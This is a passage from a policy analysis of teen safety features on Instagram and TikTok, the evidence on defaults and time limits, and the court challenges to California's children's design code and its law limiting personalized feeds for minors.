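Meta began moving teenagers into Instagram Teen Accounts in September 2024. These accounts are private by default, restrict messages from strangers, use the strictest content setting, mute notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and show a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes. Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports the most thorough outside test. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer and whistleblower, ran a first round in March 2025 and repeated it in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, an American academic research centre. They started from Meta's list of 53 safety announcements and tested 47, leaving out four that weren't mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons.

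The testers set up accounts posing as a teenager, a supervising parent and a stranger trying to reach a child. They tried to trigger each tool and get around it, and recorded what happened. A tool scored red if it no longer existed or they could evade it in under three minutes, yellow if it worked but had serious limits, and green if it worked as Meta described.

Of the 47 tools, 30 (64%) scored red, nine scored yellow and eight (17%) scored green. All eight tools for sensitive content and five of the seven meant to limit time scored red.

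Instagram had promised a nudge to teenagers who spent more than ten minutes on one part of the app late at night, but the testers never received it. They also got no nudge after spending 45 minutes to an hour on one topic. Instagram did have an hourly reminder, but teenagers could snooze it for the rest of the day. To cut down notifications, they had to go through 50 switches on ten screens.

One failure was in how Instagram ranks posts. Users can mark a post "Not Interested", which should make similar posts less likely to appear. The testers marked a series of videos of graphic injuries this way but were then shown more, including videos of people breaking bones. They used only a handful of accounts, too few to show how often the button fails, but a teenager who uses it has little way of knowing whether it worked.

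The 64% figure needs some care because the scoring is strict. A tool that only reduces harm can't score green, and one that protects most teenagers but that a determined 15-year-old can get around scores red. The scoring also gives a minor tool the same weight as the rule on messages from strangers. The researchers state that they did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. Of the groups behind the report, Cybersecurity for Democracy does not endorse legislation, but Fairplay and the others campaign for the Kids Online Safety Act.

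Meta rejected the findings. According to the BBC's *Instagram teen accounts still show suicide content, study claims*, the company said the report misrepresented its tools and that it had moved some of the tools reported missing, such as "Take a Break", into other features. It also said that teenagers placed in the accounts "spent less time on Instagram at night". This could be true even if most of the tools failed, because muting notifications overnight may be enough to reduce late use. But Meta's statement gave no figures or comparison group, so outsiders can't check the claim.

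No one seems to have repeated the 47-tool test. TIME reported on a later survey of children who used Teen Accounts. Of those who had received unwanted messages, nearly 60% said some came from people they believed to be adults. Meta called that report "deeply subjective". The survey relies on children's guesses about strangers' ages, and it does not measure time spent.

### Ofcom's trial of a preselected setting

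Ofcom's *Testing user controls with children* (2025) isolates the effect of a default better than the other two tests. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, recruited 2,403 children aged 13 to 17 in October and November 2024. Each child signed up to VidScroll, a mock video platform, and chose between seeing all types of content and asking the platform not to recommend harmful content. The researchers randomly assigned each child to one of four versions of the screen that offered this choice.

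| Version of the screen | Chose "Don't recommend" |
|---|---|
| Nothing preselected, "Show all" listed first | 51% |
| Nothing preselected, "Don't recommend" listed first | 54% |
| "Don't recommend" listed first and preselected | 69% |
| The same, plus a message that the content would still be available | 63% |

Ofcom compares the 69% with both versions that had nothing preselected. The third version changed the order of the options as well as preselecting one, so the fairer comparison is with 54%. By that comparison, the default itself had an effect of about 15 percentage points, which is still large for one ticked box.

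The added message was meant to reassure children, but it may have backfired, mostly among boys. Of the boys, 68% kept the default without the message and 55% kept it with the message. Among girls, the figures were 70% without it and 72% with it.

The 69% is a poor guide to what would happen on TikTok. Children typically spent six or seven seconds on the choice. A parent had just handed them the device, and one child explained the safer choice by writing, "My parent wouldn't approve." The videos that followed were harmless whichever option a child picked, so children gave up nothing by choosing the safer setting. No one running VidScroll had a reason to talk them out of it later. Ofcom advises putting more confidence in the differences between versions than in the percentages, and its *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025) concludes that defaults are "not a foolproof method for changing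 behaviour". About four in ten of the children who chose to see everything said they knew they could change the setting later.

The trial tested a content filter. It gives some reason to expect that teenagers would keep other protective defaults, such as autoplay switched off, but it didn't test those defaults or measure whether anyone watched less.

### Autoplay, notifications and curfews

The most relevant evidence on autoplay and notifications again comes from TikTok's own tests. Massachusetts says that autoplay increased the time people spent in the app, and that push notifications and the red badges on the app's icon increased retention and the number of daily users. The sizes of the last two effects are redacted in the complaint. Switching these features off should therefore reduce use, although a teenager who already opens the app out of habit may do so without reminders.

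According to the Hawaii Attorney General's complaint (2025), TikTok eventually stopped sending teenagers notifications during certain night-time hours, but almost 20% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were still active between midnight and 5 a.m. Without a figure from before the change, it's impossible to tell whether stopping the notifications reduced night-time use.

Twitter found that its ranked feed kept people on the site longer, which suggests that a non-personalized default would cut use, at least at first. But its tests weren't specific to teenagers.

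The British government tested blunter restrictions in 2026. DSIT's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) followed 309 families for a month. Some teenagers could use apps for only 15 minutes a day, some had no access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and some lost selected apps altogether. Researchers interviewed the children and their parents before and after the pilot.

All three groups reported better sleep and concentration, according to ICT Business' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*. The curfew improved sleep most consistently and was the easiest to keep up. Removing the apps improved concentration the most but also did the most damage to teenagers' social lives.

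These accounts are encouraging, but they come from families who had agreed to take part, and DSIT warns that the study cannot establish cause and effect. The restrictions were also much tougher than anything the platforms offer. The UK government's *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews* (2026) describes an original plan for a cap of one hour a day, which would have made a more useful comparison with TikTok's prompt. The midnight curfew the government has proposed for 16- and 17-year-olds is milder than the pilot's, and they could turn it off.

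### Controls that families have to find

Parental controls can impose stricter limits than these prompts, but parents have to turn them on. TikTok's Family Pairing links a parent's account to a teenager's and lets the parent set the daily limit. According to Massachusetts's complaint, TikTok expected Family Pairing to have no effect on time spent because of "[l]ow adoption rates", and later found in its research that families did not use it, mainly because they didn't know it existed. The complaint doesn't give the share of parents who had turned it on. TikTok made the same forecast, for the same reason, about a setting that let users mute notifications.

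A survey in Ofcom's trial suggests that roughly 16% of children have used a setting that restricts the content of their feed. In the sample, 42% said they had at some point changed a setting to affect what they saw. Most of them had blocked someone, and only 39% of that 42% had restricted their feed's content.

*Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), a report by the British family advice organization Parent Zone, counted 121 tools on eight platforms in 2023 and 747 on the same platforms in 2026. The number rose partly because the second count treated every option in a bundle as a separate tool. The tools had become quicker to use, but a researcher who knew social media well still needed three and a half hours to find and activate them all, including those on a few added services. X asks for a parent's identity document and the child's birth certificate before turning on parental supervision,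 and says this can take up to 60 days.

### How lost time can come back

None of the features in these tests required a company to change what its ranking system optimized. A pop-up after 60 minutes, for example, does not change the objective of TikTok's feed, whatever that objective is. According to *TikTok Algo 101*, an internal document quoted in Hawaii's complaint and described by the *New York Times* in 2021, TikTok wanted more daily users and therefore optimized the feed for whether people came back and how much time they spent. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, said in April 2023 that its goal was "not to optimize and maximize time spent".

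A default can still change behaviour by changing the conditions in which the system works. Suppose, hypothetically, that a teenager opens an app eight times a day for 12 minutes each time, 96 minutes in total. A new default silences notifications at night, and she now opens the app seven times, so her total falls to 84 minutes. This reduction is a real gain, and a test in the first week would detect it.

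But the company still runs experiments and keeps whichever version holds people longest. Over the next few months, it finds a slightly better mix of videos and better times to send its daytime notifications. Her average visit grows to 13.5 minutes, and she is back to almost 95 minutes a day. Nobody at the company has to plan this, because the ranking system learns from what users do. If autoplay is off and she has to tap to start each video, it learns which videos get her to tap.

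This recovery is an inference, and none of the tests followed teenagers long enough to detect it. But parts of the mechanism appear in TikTok's documents. One presentation, which both Hawaii and Massachusetts quote, describes the aim as finding the best time and number of notifications "for every user" to maximize daily users and retention. If a law bans notifications at night, software with that aim can still optimize them for the remaining hours.

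TikTok presented its "Refresh" button as a way for users to start again with a new feed, which could help a teenager whose feed had filled up with videos about self-harm. Massachusetts alleges that the reset lasted for only 200 videos, after which the system went back to using everything it had learned about the user before the reset. If each video lasts eight seconds, 200 videos take about 27 minutes.

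A company could test whether people's time on an app recovers after a new default reduces it by withholding the default from a small random group and comparing the two groups' total use a year later. TikTok has run this kind of experiment on a safety measure. In 2021, it changed its algorithm to stop flooding people with harmful content but kept 10% of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. It wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky". The article, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, does not report the result.

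The group without the protection included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. His feed had shown him videos about suicide and depression. TikTok says that the test was routine and that it has since refined its methods. Its internal review recommended keeping such groups below 1% of users and ending the tests after seven days. These limits would expose far fewer children to the older feed, but a week is too short to show whether a system has recovered the user time it lost.

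## The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in court

The public learned about TikTok's tests only from lawsuits and journalists. In 2022, California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which would have required companies to assess in writing how their products might harm children and to give those assessments to the state's attorney general on request.

No company has had to complete the assessments. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued before the Act took effect, and federal courts have blocked the requirement since September 2023. Just under half of the Act's provisions took effect in April 2026. Five months later, California passed a new version to replace the whole Act.

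### What the 2022 Act required

The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) observed in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that California's legislators had copied the British provisions and left judges to reconcile them with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Unlike Britain's standards, California's duties were binding in themselves and carried their own penalties.

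The Act covered for-profit businesses above a certain size, including those with more than $25 million in annual revenue, if people under 18 were likely to use their online services. It listed six indicators of likely use. A service qualified if reliable evidence or the company's own research showed that many children routinely used it. It also qualified if it was directed to children under federal privacy law, closely resembled a service that many children used, carried advertisements marketed to children, or had features known to interest them, such as games and cartoons.

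This definition does not require user-generated content, so a companion chatbot with many teenage users would qualify. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would probably not cover such a chatbot.

The Act centred on impact assessments. For each service or feature that children were likely to use, a company had to report any risk of "material detriment to children" from the way it handled data. It had to consider the product's design, algorithms, autoplay and harmful content where relevant, and write a plan to reduce the risks. A company that tuned its feed to increase children's watch time would have had to discuss this in a document the attorney general could read.

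The Act also required companies to estimate users' ages, with more certainty where their data practices carried more risk, or to give all users, including adults, the protections meant for children. Children's default settings had to provide a high level of privacy unless the company could show a compelling reason why another setting was in "the best interests of children".

Four rules limited the use of children's personal information:

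- Companies could not use it in a way they knew, or had reason to know, was "materially detrimental to the physical health, mental health, or well-being of a child".
- They could not profile a child by default unless they had appropriate safeguards and the profiling was either necessary for a service the child had requested or in children's best interests.
- They could not collect, keep, share or sell information they did not need.
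- They could not reuse information for a new purpose.

The last two rules also had exceptions for children's best interests.

A separate rule covered dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Companies could not use them to get unnecessary data from children, weaken children's privacy, or lead children to do anything materially detrimental to themselves. The last prohibition went further than the British standard on nudges.

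The remaining duties were more modest. Companies had to write their terms in language children could understand, enforce their own published policies, provide tools for privacy requests, and signal to a child when a parent or anyone else was monitoring them. They could collect a child's precise location by default only when strictly necessary, and could not use data collected to estimate age for any other purpose.

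Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. The penalties were up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one, so a violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company up to $250 million if it was negligent or $750 million if it was intentional. However, a company that had substantially complied with the assessment duty would get a warning and 90 days to fix other violations without a penalty.

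### Why the assessments stayed blocked

On 18 September 2023, Judge Beth Labson Freeman issued a preliminary injunction against the whole Act, blocking it while the case continued. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the injunction but kept the assessments blocked.

The judges objected that the assessments compelled companies to give opinions on a controversial subject, namely whether their services might harm children. They also objected that the assessments made companies censors for the state, because several of the factors companies had to consider involved judging content or proxies for it. California replied that the assessments concerned data practices and never mentioned content, but the Act defined those practices through a list that included harmful content.

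A law that regulates speech by its content has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Ninth Circuit accepted that protecting children mattered but did not think California needed to force companies to write assessments containing subjective opinions about harmful content. The court could block this requirement for every company the Act covered because the same problem arose for all of them. It also blocked the 90-day cure period, since the wording of that provision depended on the assessments.

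This ruling removed the part of the Act most likely to reveal what a ranking system optimizes. A narrower version might do better in court, because a company can report how many minutes a ranking change adds to a teenager's day without judging the content of any video. But algorithms and autoplay were on the list that troubled the judges, and it isn't clear how they would treat an assessment limited to those features.

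When the case returned to Freeman, NetChoice added the broader argument that every duty in the Act depended on content, because a company could find out whether children were likely to use its service only by examining the service's content. Freeman agreed on 13 March 2025 and blocked the whole Act again. She also blocked seven provisions individually, in case the appeals court disagreed.

NetChoice also argued that the Act conflicted with federal privacy law and with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from much liability for what users post. But Freeman found those claims unlikely to succeed, partly because neither side had developed them properly.

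### What a facial challenge has to prove

NetChoice brought a facial challenge, asking the courts to strike down the Act in general. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues only that the law is unconstitutional in its own case. A successful facial challenge has a broader effect, but the challenger bears a much heavier burden of proof.

The Supreme Court set out that burden in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. A court first has to establish which activities by which companies the law regulates. It then decides which applications of the law are unconstitutional, and strikes down the law only if those are substantial compared with the legitimate ones.

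Suppose a law violates the free speech rights of 40 social networks. A facial challenge will probably fail if the law also covers 960 payment and taxi apps whose free speech rights it doesn't violate, but will probably succeed if the law covers only 50 companies in total. Courts need to know roughly what else the law covers to tell these cases apart, though they don't literally count companies.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, decided on 12 March 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice had not shown this. California had pointed out that children can use Lyft, Ticketmaster and Venmo, and NetChoice never directly addressed those examples. The judges also held that any one of the six indicators is enough to bring a company under the Act. A company that knows from its audience data that many of its users are children therefore doesn't have to examine its content to know whether the Act applies.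 The court therefore lifted the injunction against the Act as a whole.

The Ninth Circuit conceded that it might be "unrealistic" to expect anyone to survey every service a law covers, but said NetChoice could have brought as-applied claims for its members. NetChoice had included some in its complaint, but its request for the second injunction devoted only one sentence to them.

This standard burdens the legal system as well as trade groups. Masnick (2026) reports on the technology site Techdirt that the Florida case is still heading for trial after *Moody*, even though the federal judge who first found the law unconstitutional in 2021 said in 2026 that it was "literally impossible" to obey. A law that survives a facial challenge may still be unconstitutional as applied to the companies it affects most, and courts can take years to decide whether it is.

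NetChoice had also relied on trial court rulings against social media laws in Georgia, Ohio, Utah and other states. The Ninth Circuit thought those laws were different because they singled out social platforms. The Georgia precedent has since weakened further because the Eleventh Circuit rejected NetChoice's challenge in October 2026, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

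The age estimation duty also survived for now because of the lack of evidence. Freeman had assumed that companies would have to collect sensitive new data to estimate ages, but California had submitted evidence of methods that need no extra data. A company can also avoid estimating ages by giving all users the protections it would give children. The Ninth Circuit left one problem for the district court. How certain a company must be of a user's age depends on the risks of its "data management practices", a phrase that also appeared in the assessment duty. If the phrase means the same thing in both places, companies may have to judge content to decide how carefully to check ages.

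### Why "materially detrimental" was too vague

The rules on data use and dark patterns failed for a different reason: they were too vague. Freeman had found that NetChoice was unlikely to prove that these rules violated the First Amendment on their face. But the Constitution also bars laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they prohibit, or that they invite arbitrary enforcement. Judges apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech.

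California argued that "materially detrimental" plainly meant causing meaningful harm to a child's physical or mental state, or to their overall health and happiness. Its examples were using a child's information to connect them with an abuser, or to recommend tobacco, alcohol or gambling. The Ninth Circuit considered these to be extreme cases. Nothing in the Act helped companies decide whether the harder cases of sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings counted.

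Sleep loss and distraction are also the most ordinary harms of a product built to hold attention. A change to a company's ranking weights could make a million teenagers go to bed ten minutes later on average. Most would hardly notice, but several thousand could lose an hour of sleep and struggle at school. The company could measure all of this and still not know whether it had broken the law. California's examples were clear because they involved a dangerous person or product, but harm from time spent is a matter of degree, and the Act set no threshold.

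The drafters made this harder by writing about harm to "a child". The court read this to mean that a company with millions of young users could be liable if one of them suffered a harm that a regulator considered material. The penalty for one child would have been small, but a company could hardly design a product that never upset anyone.

The phrase "best interests of children" also failed, although California judges use a similar one in family law to decide custody and guardianship. Those judges hear evidence about one child and avoid general rules because every family is different. Under the Act, a company would have had to decide in advance whether a feature was in the interests of every child who might use it. Profiling might help a lonely 16-year-old find a support group but keep another awake until three in the morning. The family courts' method can't weigh the benefit to one child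 against the harm to the other because it was designed for individual cases, not groups.

California's remaining defence was that a company broke the law only if it knew of the harm or had reason to know. A knowledge requirement helps when the forbidden result is clear and only the facts are in doubt. The Ninth Circuit compared the Act with the federal crime of possessing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient in some cold medicines, with reason to believe that someone will make illegal drugs from it. People know what an illegal drug is, so those cases depend on what the defendant knew. Under California's Act, a company with perfect data on its users' sleep would still not know how much lost sleep amounted to material detriment.

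The dark patterns rule had the same defect. California could cite a legal definition of "dark pattern", but the definition did not help a company work out which harmful actions it must not encourage.

The court may have blocked more than it needed to. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, pointed out in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) that "best interests" appeared only in the exceptions to the rules. A company that never profiled children by default would have complied with the profiling ban whatever the phrase meant. The vagueness affected only companies that wanted to use the exception, yet the injunction covers the whole rule.

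Rules that describe a mechanism seem easier to defend than rules that describe a harm. In a 2025 case also called *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a different Ninth Circuit panel found that "addictive feed", the central term in California's limits on personalized feeds for minors, was not too vague. An engineer can check whether a feed uses a child's data more easily than whether it has damaged a child's well-being.

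### What took effect in April 2026

Freeman had also blocked the Act because the 90-day cure period was missing. The judge reasoned that legislators would not have passed the Act without the cure period, so the rest could not take effect without it. The Ninth Circuit found too little evidence for this. Under California law, the test is whether legislators would have preferred the remaining provisions to nothing. They had added the cure period in August 2022, shortly before passing the bill, but they also made several other changes then. The court sent the question back to Freeman and lifted the injunction on the rest of the Act in the meantime, so companies faced the surviving duties without a cure period.

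On 3 April 2026, the court issued its mandate, the formal order that puts a ruling into effect, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *April 3 Update* (2026). The provisions then stood as follows.

| Provision | Status | Possible effect on a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments and plans to reduce risks | Blocked | Would have put algorithms and autoplay in writing |
| No materially detrimental use of children's data | Blocked | Could have covered a formula tuned for watch time |
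| Profiling off by default | Blocked | Could have removed personal predictions |
| Limits on collecting and reusing data | Blocked | Would have restricted the data behind predictions |
| Dark patterns | Blocked | Could have covered designs that keep children scrolling |
| Age estimation, or child protections for everyone | In force | None directly |
| High-privacy default settings | In force | Probably small |
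| Limits on precise location data | In force | Removes one input |
| No other use of data collected to estimate age | In force | Keeps that data out of the ranking |
| Readable terms, monitoring signals, privacy tools | In force | None |
| Enforcing the company's own policies | Disputed | None directly |

The appeals court never considered the provision in the last row, so lawyers disagree about whether it is in effect. Marmor (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, treats it as blocked because California did not appeal that part of Freeman's order. Wiley Rein lists it as in effect. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) attributes the confusion to the court's final instruction, which lifted the injunction against everything except the data and dark pattern rules and so would seem to unblock this provision too.

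The default settings rule survived, even though its exception uses the same "best interests" phrase that led the court to block the profiling rule. NetChoice had never challenged the default settings rule separately. California could argue that a switch for personalized recommendations is a privacy setting and must be off by default. But the Act has a separate rule for profiling, and the injunction blocks that rule.

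Two of the surviving rules limit the data a ranking system can use. A company that normally uses a child's precise location to predict what they will watch must usually stop, and it can't use data from its age checks for those predictions. Neither rule changes what the system is designed to increase, so Post A in the earlier example would still rank first.

There is no public evidence that companies changed anything to comply with these duties, or that California has enforced them. *Much of Calif. kids' code can go into effect, Ninth Circuit says* (Swift, 2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the March ruling "a critical win". But *South Carolina Enacts Immediately Effective Novel AADC*, by the law firm ZwillGen, reported that Bonta had not announced whether the state would enforce the provisions. In early July 2026, NetChoice's timeline of the case still ended with the March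 ruling, and no later decision by the district court has been found.

Even a count of company announcements, like Wood's for Britain, would be hard to interpret in California. Instagram had made teenagers' accounts private by default well before April 2026, so a high-privacy setting on Instagram would not prove that the Act had worked.

### Two readings of the ruling

NetChoice called the March decision a major victory. It said that it had challenged six substantive provisions, that five remain blocked, and that the sixth, on age estimation, is "hanging by a thread". This is correct, but NetChoice counted each data rule separately and left out everything it did not challenge individually in this appeal. Of the Act's 18 numbered duties and prohibitions, nine were blocked in April, eight were in force and one was in dispute. The court decided only that NetChoice's challenge to the blocked provisions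 was likely to succeed, though NetChoice presents them as unconstitutional.

On the question of what feeds optimize, though, NetChoice's count is more accurate than the even split suggests, because the nine include every rule that could have changed a ranking formula's target.

EPIC called the injunction "a small victory". It argued that the court had objected to particular words and that legislators could delete them while keeping the limits on data and manipulation. Common Sense Media, a charity that advises families on media, had filed a brief in support of the Act. Its adviser Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, draws four lessons from the court's recent decisions:

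1. Define the companies a law covers by their audience or design features, not their content.
2. Let companies and users choose among age checks that protect privacy.
3. Treat age estimation for privacy or design protections differently from age checks that restrict access to content.
4. Define vague terms or leave them out.

The EPIC and Common Sense Media reply is right about the law, since a finding of vagueness is easier to fix than a finding that the state may not regulate something at all. But this doesn't apply to the assessments, which the court blocked on free speech grounds. A legislature that replaces a vague word with a precise one also has to decide which harms to leave out.

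### Codes in other states

EPIC and Johnson cite newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina as evidence that better drafting is possible. According to EPIC, these codes don't use the terms the Ninth Circuit rejected. Maryland's older code is more vulnerable to legal challenge because it requires companies to ensure that their products serve the "best interests of children", as Marmor points out. None of the four states is in the Ninth Circuit, so its ruling doesn't bind their courts, although judges there may find it persuasive.

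By mid-March 2026, NetChoice had sued over the California, Maryland and South Carolina codes. The Maryland case tests the old wording. The South Carolina case is more relevant to EPIC's argument. According to ZwillGen, the governor signed South Carolina's code on 5 February 2026, and it took effect the same day.

South Carolina avoided the vague terms but was still sued. Its wording deprived NetChoice of one argument, but the California case shows that many others are available, including free speech, conflicts with federal law and limits on a state's power over interstate commerce. South Carolina may win, but in March the case was still too new for any appeals court to have tested the revised wording.

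NetChoice had not sued over the Vermont and Nebraska codes by then. Careful drafting may have discouraged the group, or it may have had more urgent cases. Together, the four states give some support to the claim that legislators can draft codes that avoid the vagueness problem, but they don't yet show that a redrafted code can survive a full challenge.

### California's second attempt

California's own revision is a better test of what redrafting can save, because the new text follows the same plan as the old one. Buffy Wicks, the State Assembly member who wrote the 2022 Act, introduced the replacement, AB 2246. Legislative staff read the ruling much as EPIC did. The California State Assembly's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026) suggests that most of the Act is constitutional or could become so if legislators cut the vague language. The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now, overstated the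 ruling when it told legislators that the court had upheld the age rules. The judges had only found too little evidence to block them.

The State Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 27 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2246* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September. Legislators did not pass it as an urgency measure, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. The text published by CalMatters (2026) differs from the 2022 Act in several ways.

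| | 2022 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Required | Removed |
| Psychological harm | "Materially detrimental" to "a child" | Severe and foreseeable, to "a reasonable child" |
| Exceptions to the profiling default | A service the child requested, or children's best interests | A service the child is using, or a child's safety, privacy or education |
| Dark patterns | Covered data, privacy and any harmful action | Covers data and privacy only |
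| Time to fix a violation | 90 days | None |
| Maximum penalty per child | $2,500 or $7,500 | $5,000 or $15,000 |

A violation affecting 100,000 children could now cost up to $500 million if it was negligent, or $1.5 billion if intentional. The attorney general and other public prosecutors can bring cases. Families can't sue under the new Act, but a child can cancel any contract term that they or a parent accepted because of a design feature.

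The new wording resolves some of the Ninth Circuit's hard examples, because hurt feelings and ordinary distraction are not severe psychological harm. Sleep loss is still a hard case. It might not count as severe emotional harm, but the Act also covers foreseeable physical harm and sets no minimum severity for it. A prosecutor could argue that months of lost sleep are a physical harm, and a company could reply that being tired isn't an injury. The attorney general can issue regulations to clarify such points.

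The new Act therefore solves much of the legal problem by no longer covering milder harms. This is a reasonable trade if the alternative is a law that no one can enforce. But for most children, the effects of a feed tuned for watch time are mild, such as a late night, unfinished homework, or an hour they would rather have spent on something else. The new Act will rarely cover those effects unless they add up to something serious. The dark patterns rule has also lost the only part that might have covered endless scrolling.

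In other respects the new Act could reach further than the old one. The April draft would have barred companies from using a child's data in ways that cause an average child significant distress. The final version replaces this with a general duty to take reasonable steps to prevent the listed harms, much like the duty of care in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. This duty applies to the whole service, and choosing ranking weights is part of running the service.

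In the final text, the drafters limited that duty so that it does not require companies to monitor other people's content, restrict lawful speech or produce "any specific content ranking, recommendation, or editorial outcomes". The clause protects the Act against the argument that defeated the assessments, because without the clause a company worried about emotional harm to teenagers might remove lawful but upsetting posts. But it also gives companies a strong defence against any attempt to make them change their formulas.

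Its strength depends on the meaning of the word "specific". In the earlier example, raising w, the survey weight, puts post B ahead of post A. California might order the company to stop tuning its feed for minors' watch time and argue that the order doesn't favor any particular post. The company would answer that a rule about weights is a rule about which posts come first. I think California's reading is better, because the company's would leave the word "specific" with very little effect, but no court has interpreted the clause.

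This defence fits chatbots less well. A companion chatbot writes its own replies, so a company can't describe them as third-party content or easily call them a ranking. A company whose tuning of a chatbot foreseeably caused severe emotional harm to teenagers would have more trouble using the defence, although it might still argue that the replies are protected speech.

NetChoice could also try its coverage argument again with better evidence about the companies involved. Contrary to Johnson's first piece of advice, the new Act keeps all six coverage indicators, including the two on advertising and appealing design features that the Ninth Circuit said may require companies to review content.

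Newsom signed 12 other online safety bills the same day as the new code. One makes social media platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue liable for damages if their lack of ordinary care injures a child, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). The damages are $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times the child's actual losses, whichever is greater. The law gives platforms a financial reason to look at their ranking formulas but doesn't specify what to change.

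The code's requirement that profiling be off by default is the rule most likely to change a feed. But companies can leave profiling on if it is necessary to provide a service "with which the child is actively and knowingly engaged". Video companies can therefore make the same argument as under Britain's code, because a teenager who opens an app to watch a personalized feed is engaged with it.

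## California's limits on personalized feeds for minors

Both versions of California's design code, the 2022 Act and its 2026 replacement, let a company profile a child when a service the child has requested or is using requires it. The Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024, usually called SB 976, has no such exception and bars companies from giving minors a personalized feed unless a parent agrees. SB 976 restricts the ranking itself, while Britain's codes and California's design code mostly do not.

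### What counts as an addictive feed

The Act calls personalized feeds "addictive feeds", whether or not anyone is addicted to them. Under Public.Law's text of *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, a feed is addictive if it selects or orders other users' posts even partly based on information that the user provided or that is associated with the user or their device. The Act covers any site or app that offers such a feed as a significant part of its service. It exempts services where users interact only to trade or review things, and services that run a feed mainly for cloud storage.

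The definition covers only media that users generate or share, so it excludes chatbot replies and the films a streaming service supplies.

Until the end of 2026, the Act protects only users whom a company actually knows to be under 18, so a 13-year-old who gave a false birth date may still get the adult feed. From 1 January 2027, companies must treat every user as a minor unless they have "reasonably determined" that the user is an adult, under rules that the state's attorney general must write. Companies will then also have to give the minors' feed to adults whose age they can't determine.

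The Act also sets several defaults that only a parent can change. A summary by the California Attorney General lists a one-hour daily limit on addictive feeds, less visible counts of likes, private accounts, and a feed that doesn't use the child's data. The Act also requires a parent's consent for notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. and, for most of the year, during school hours.

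Courts have since blocked some of these rules.

| Rule | Status in autumn 2026 | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| No personalized feed without a parent's consent | Enforceable | Ranking |
| Non-personalized feed by default | Enforceable | Ranking |
| One hour a day on a personalized feed by default | Enforceable | Time |
| Private accounts by default | Not blocked | Contact |
| Age assurance | Due 1 January 2027 | Who gets the protections |
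| Hidden like counts by default | Blocked | Display |
| No notifications at night or in school hours | Blocked | Notifications |
| Annual reports on minors and parental consent | Blocked | Public information |

Here the ranking rules survived, and most of the blocked rules concern features around the feed. This is roughly the reverse of what happened to the 2022 design code.

SB 976's one-hour default is stricter than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, which a teenager can dismiss with the passcode 1234. The law requires the company to limit access to the feed, and only a verified parent can raise the limit. But the limit applies only to a personalized feed, so a teenager who reaches it could presumably switch to a chronological one.

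### One teenager's feed

A hypothetical 15-year-old in Fresno does not have her parents' consent for a personalized feed. She follows her school's football team and a baking channel. She has just searched for help with algebra, and last week she watched a dozen dieting videos to the end. The Act's definition and exceptions apply as follows to the signals a company might use.

| Signal | Can it rank her feed? | Reason |
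|---|---|---|
| When someone posted a video | Yes | It isn't information about her |
| How long users watch the video on average | Yes | It isn't information about her |
| The accounts she follows | Yes, if the videos don't play automatically | She asked for posts by those people |
| A creator she has blocked | Yes | She asked for this too |
| Her search for algebra help | Yes, for the results of that search | The company can't save the search and use it to rank her feed tomorrow |
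| The fact that she is a minor | Yes | The Act exempts signals about this |
| The dieting videos she finished | No | They are past interactions with other people's posts |
| Her likes and comments | No | Same reason |

Oddly, videos can play automatically in a feed of the country's most popular videos but not in a feed of accounts a minor follows. The feed of followed accounts uses information about the minor, so it needs an exception, and that exception doesn't cover autoplay. No exception is needed for the popular videos because that feed uses no information about the minor. Both feeds can scroll endlessly.

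The Act also restricts the use of a minor's stated preferences. Suppose a girl fills in a survey asking for fewer videos about dieting and more about space. The company probably couldn't use her answers to rank her feed without her parents' consent, because the answers are information she provided and the exception for requests covers particular posts and creators, not topics. Ofcom, by contrast, wants large platforms to act on such requests.

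### What the ranking loses and what it keeps

Posts A and B from the earlier example show the effect on the ranking. The weights are unchanged, so w, the weight on whether users call a post worth their time, is still 0. The averages for all teenagers are invented.

| | P(long watch) | P(comment) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, predicted for her | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Post B, predicted for her | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
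| Post A, average for teenagers | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Post B, average for teenagers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

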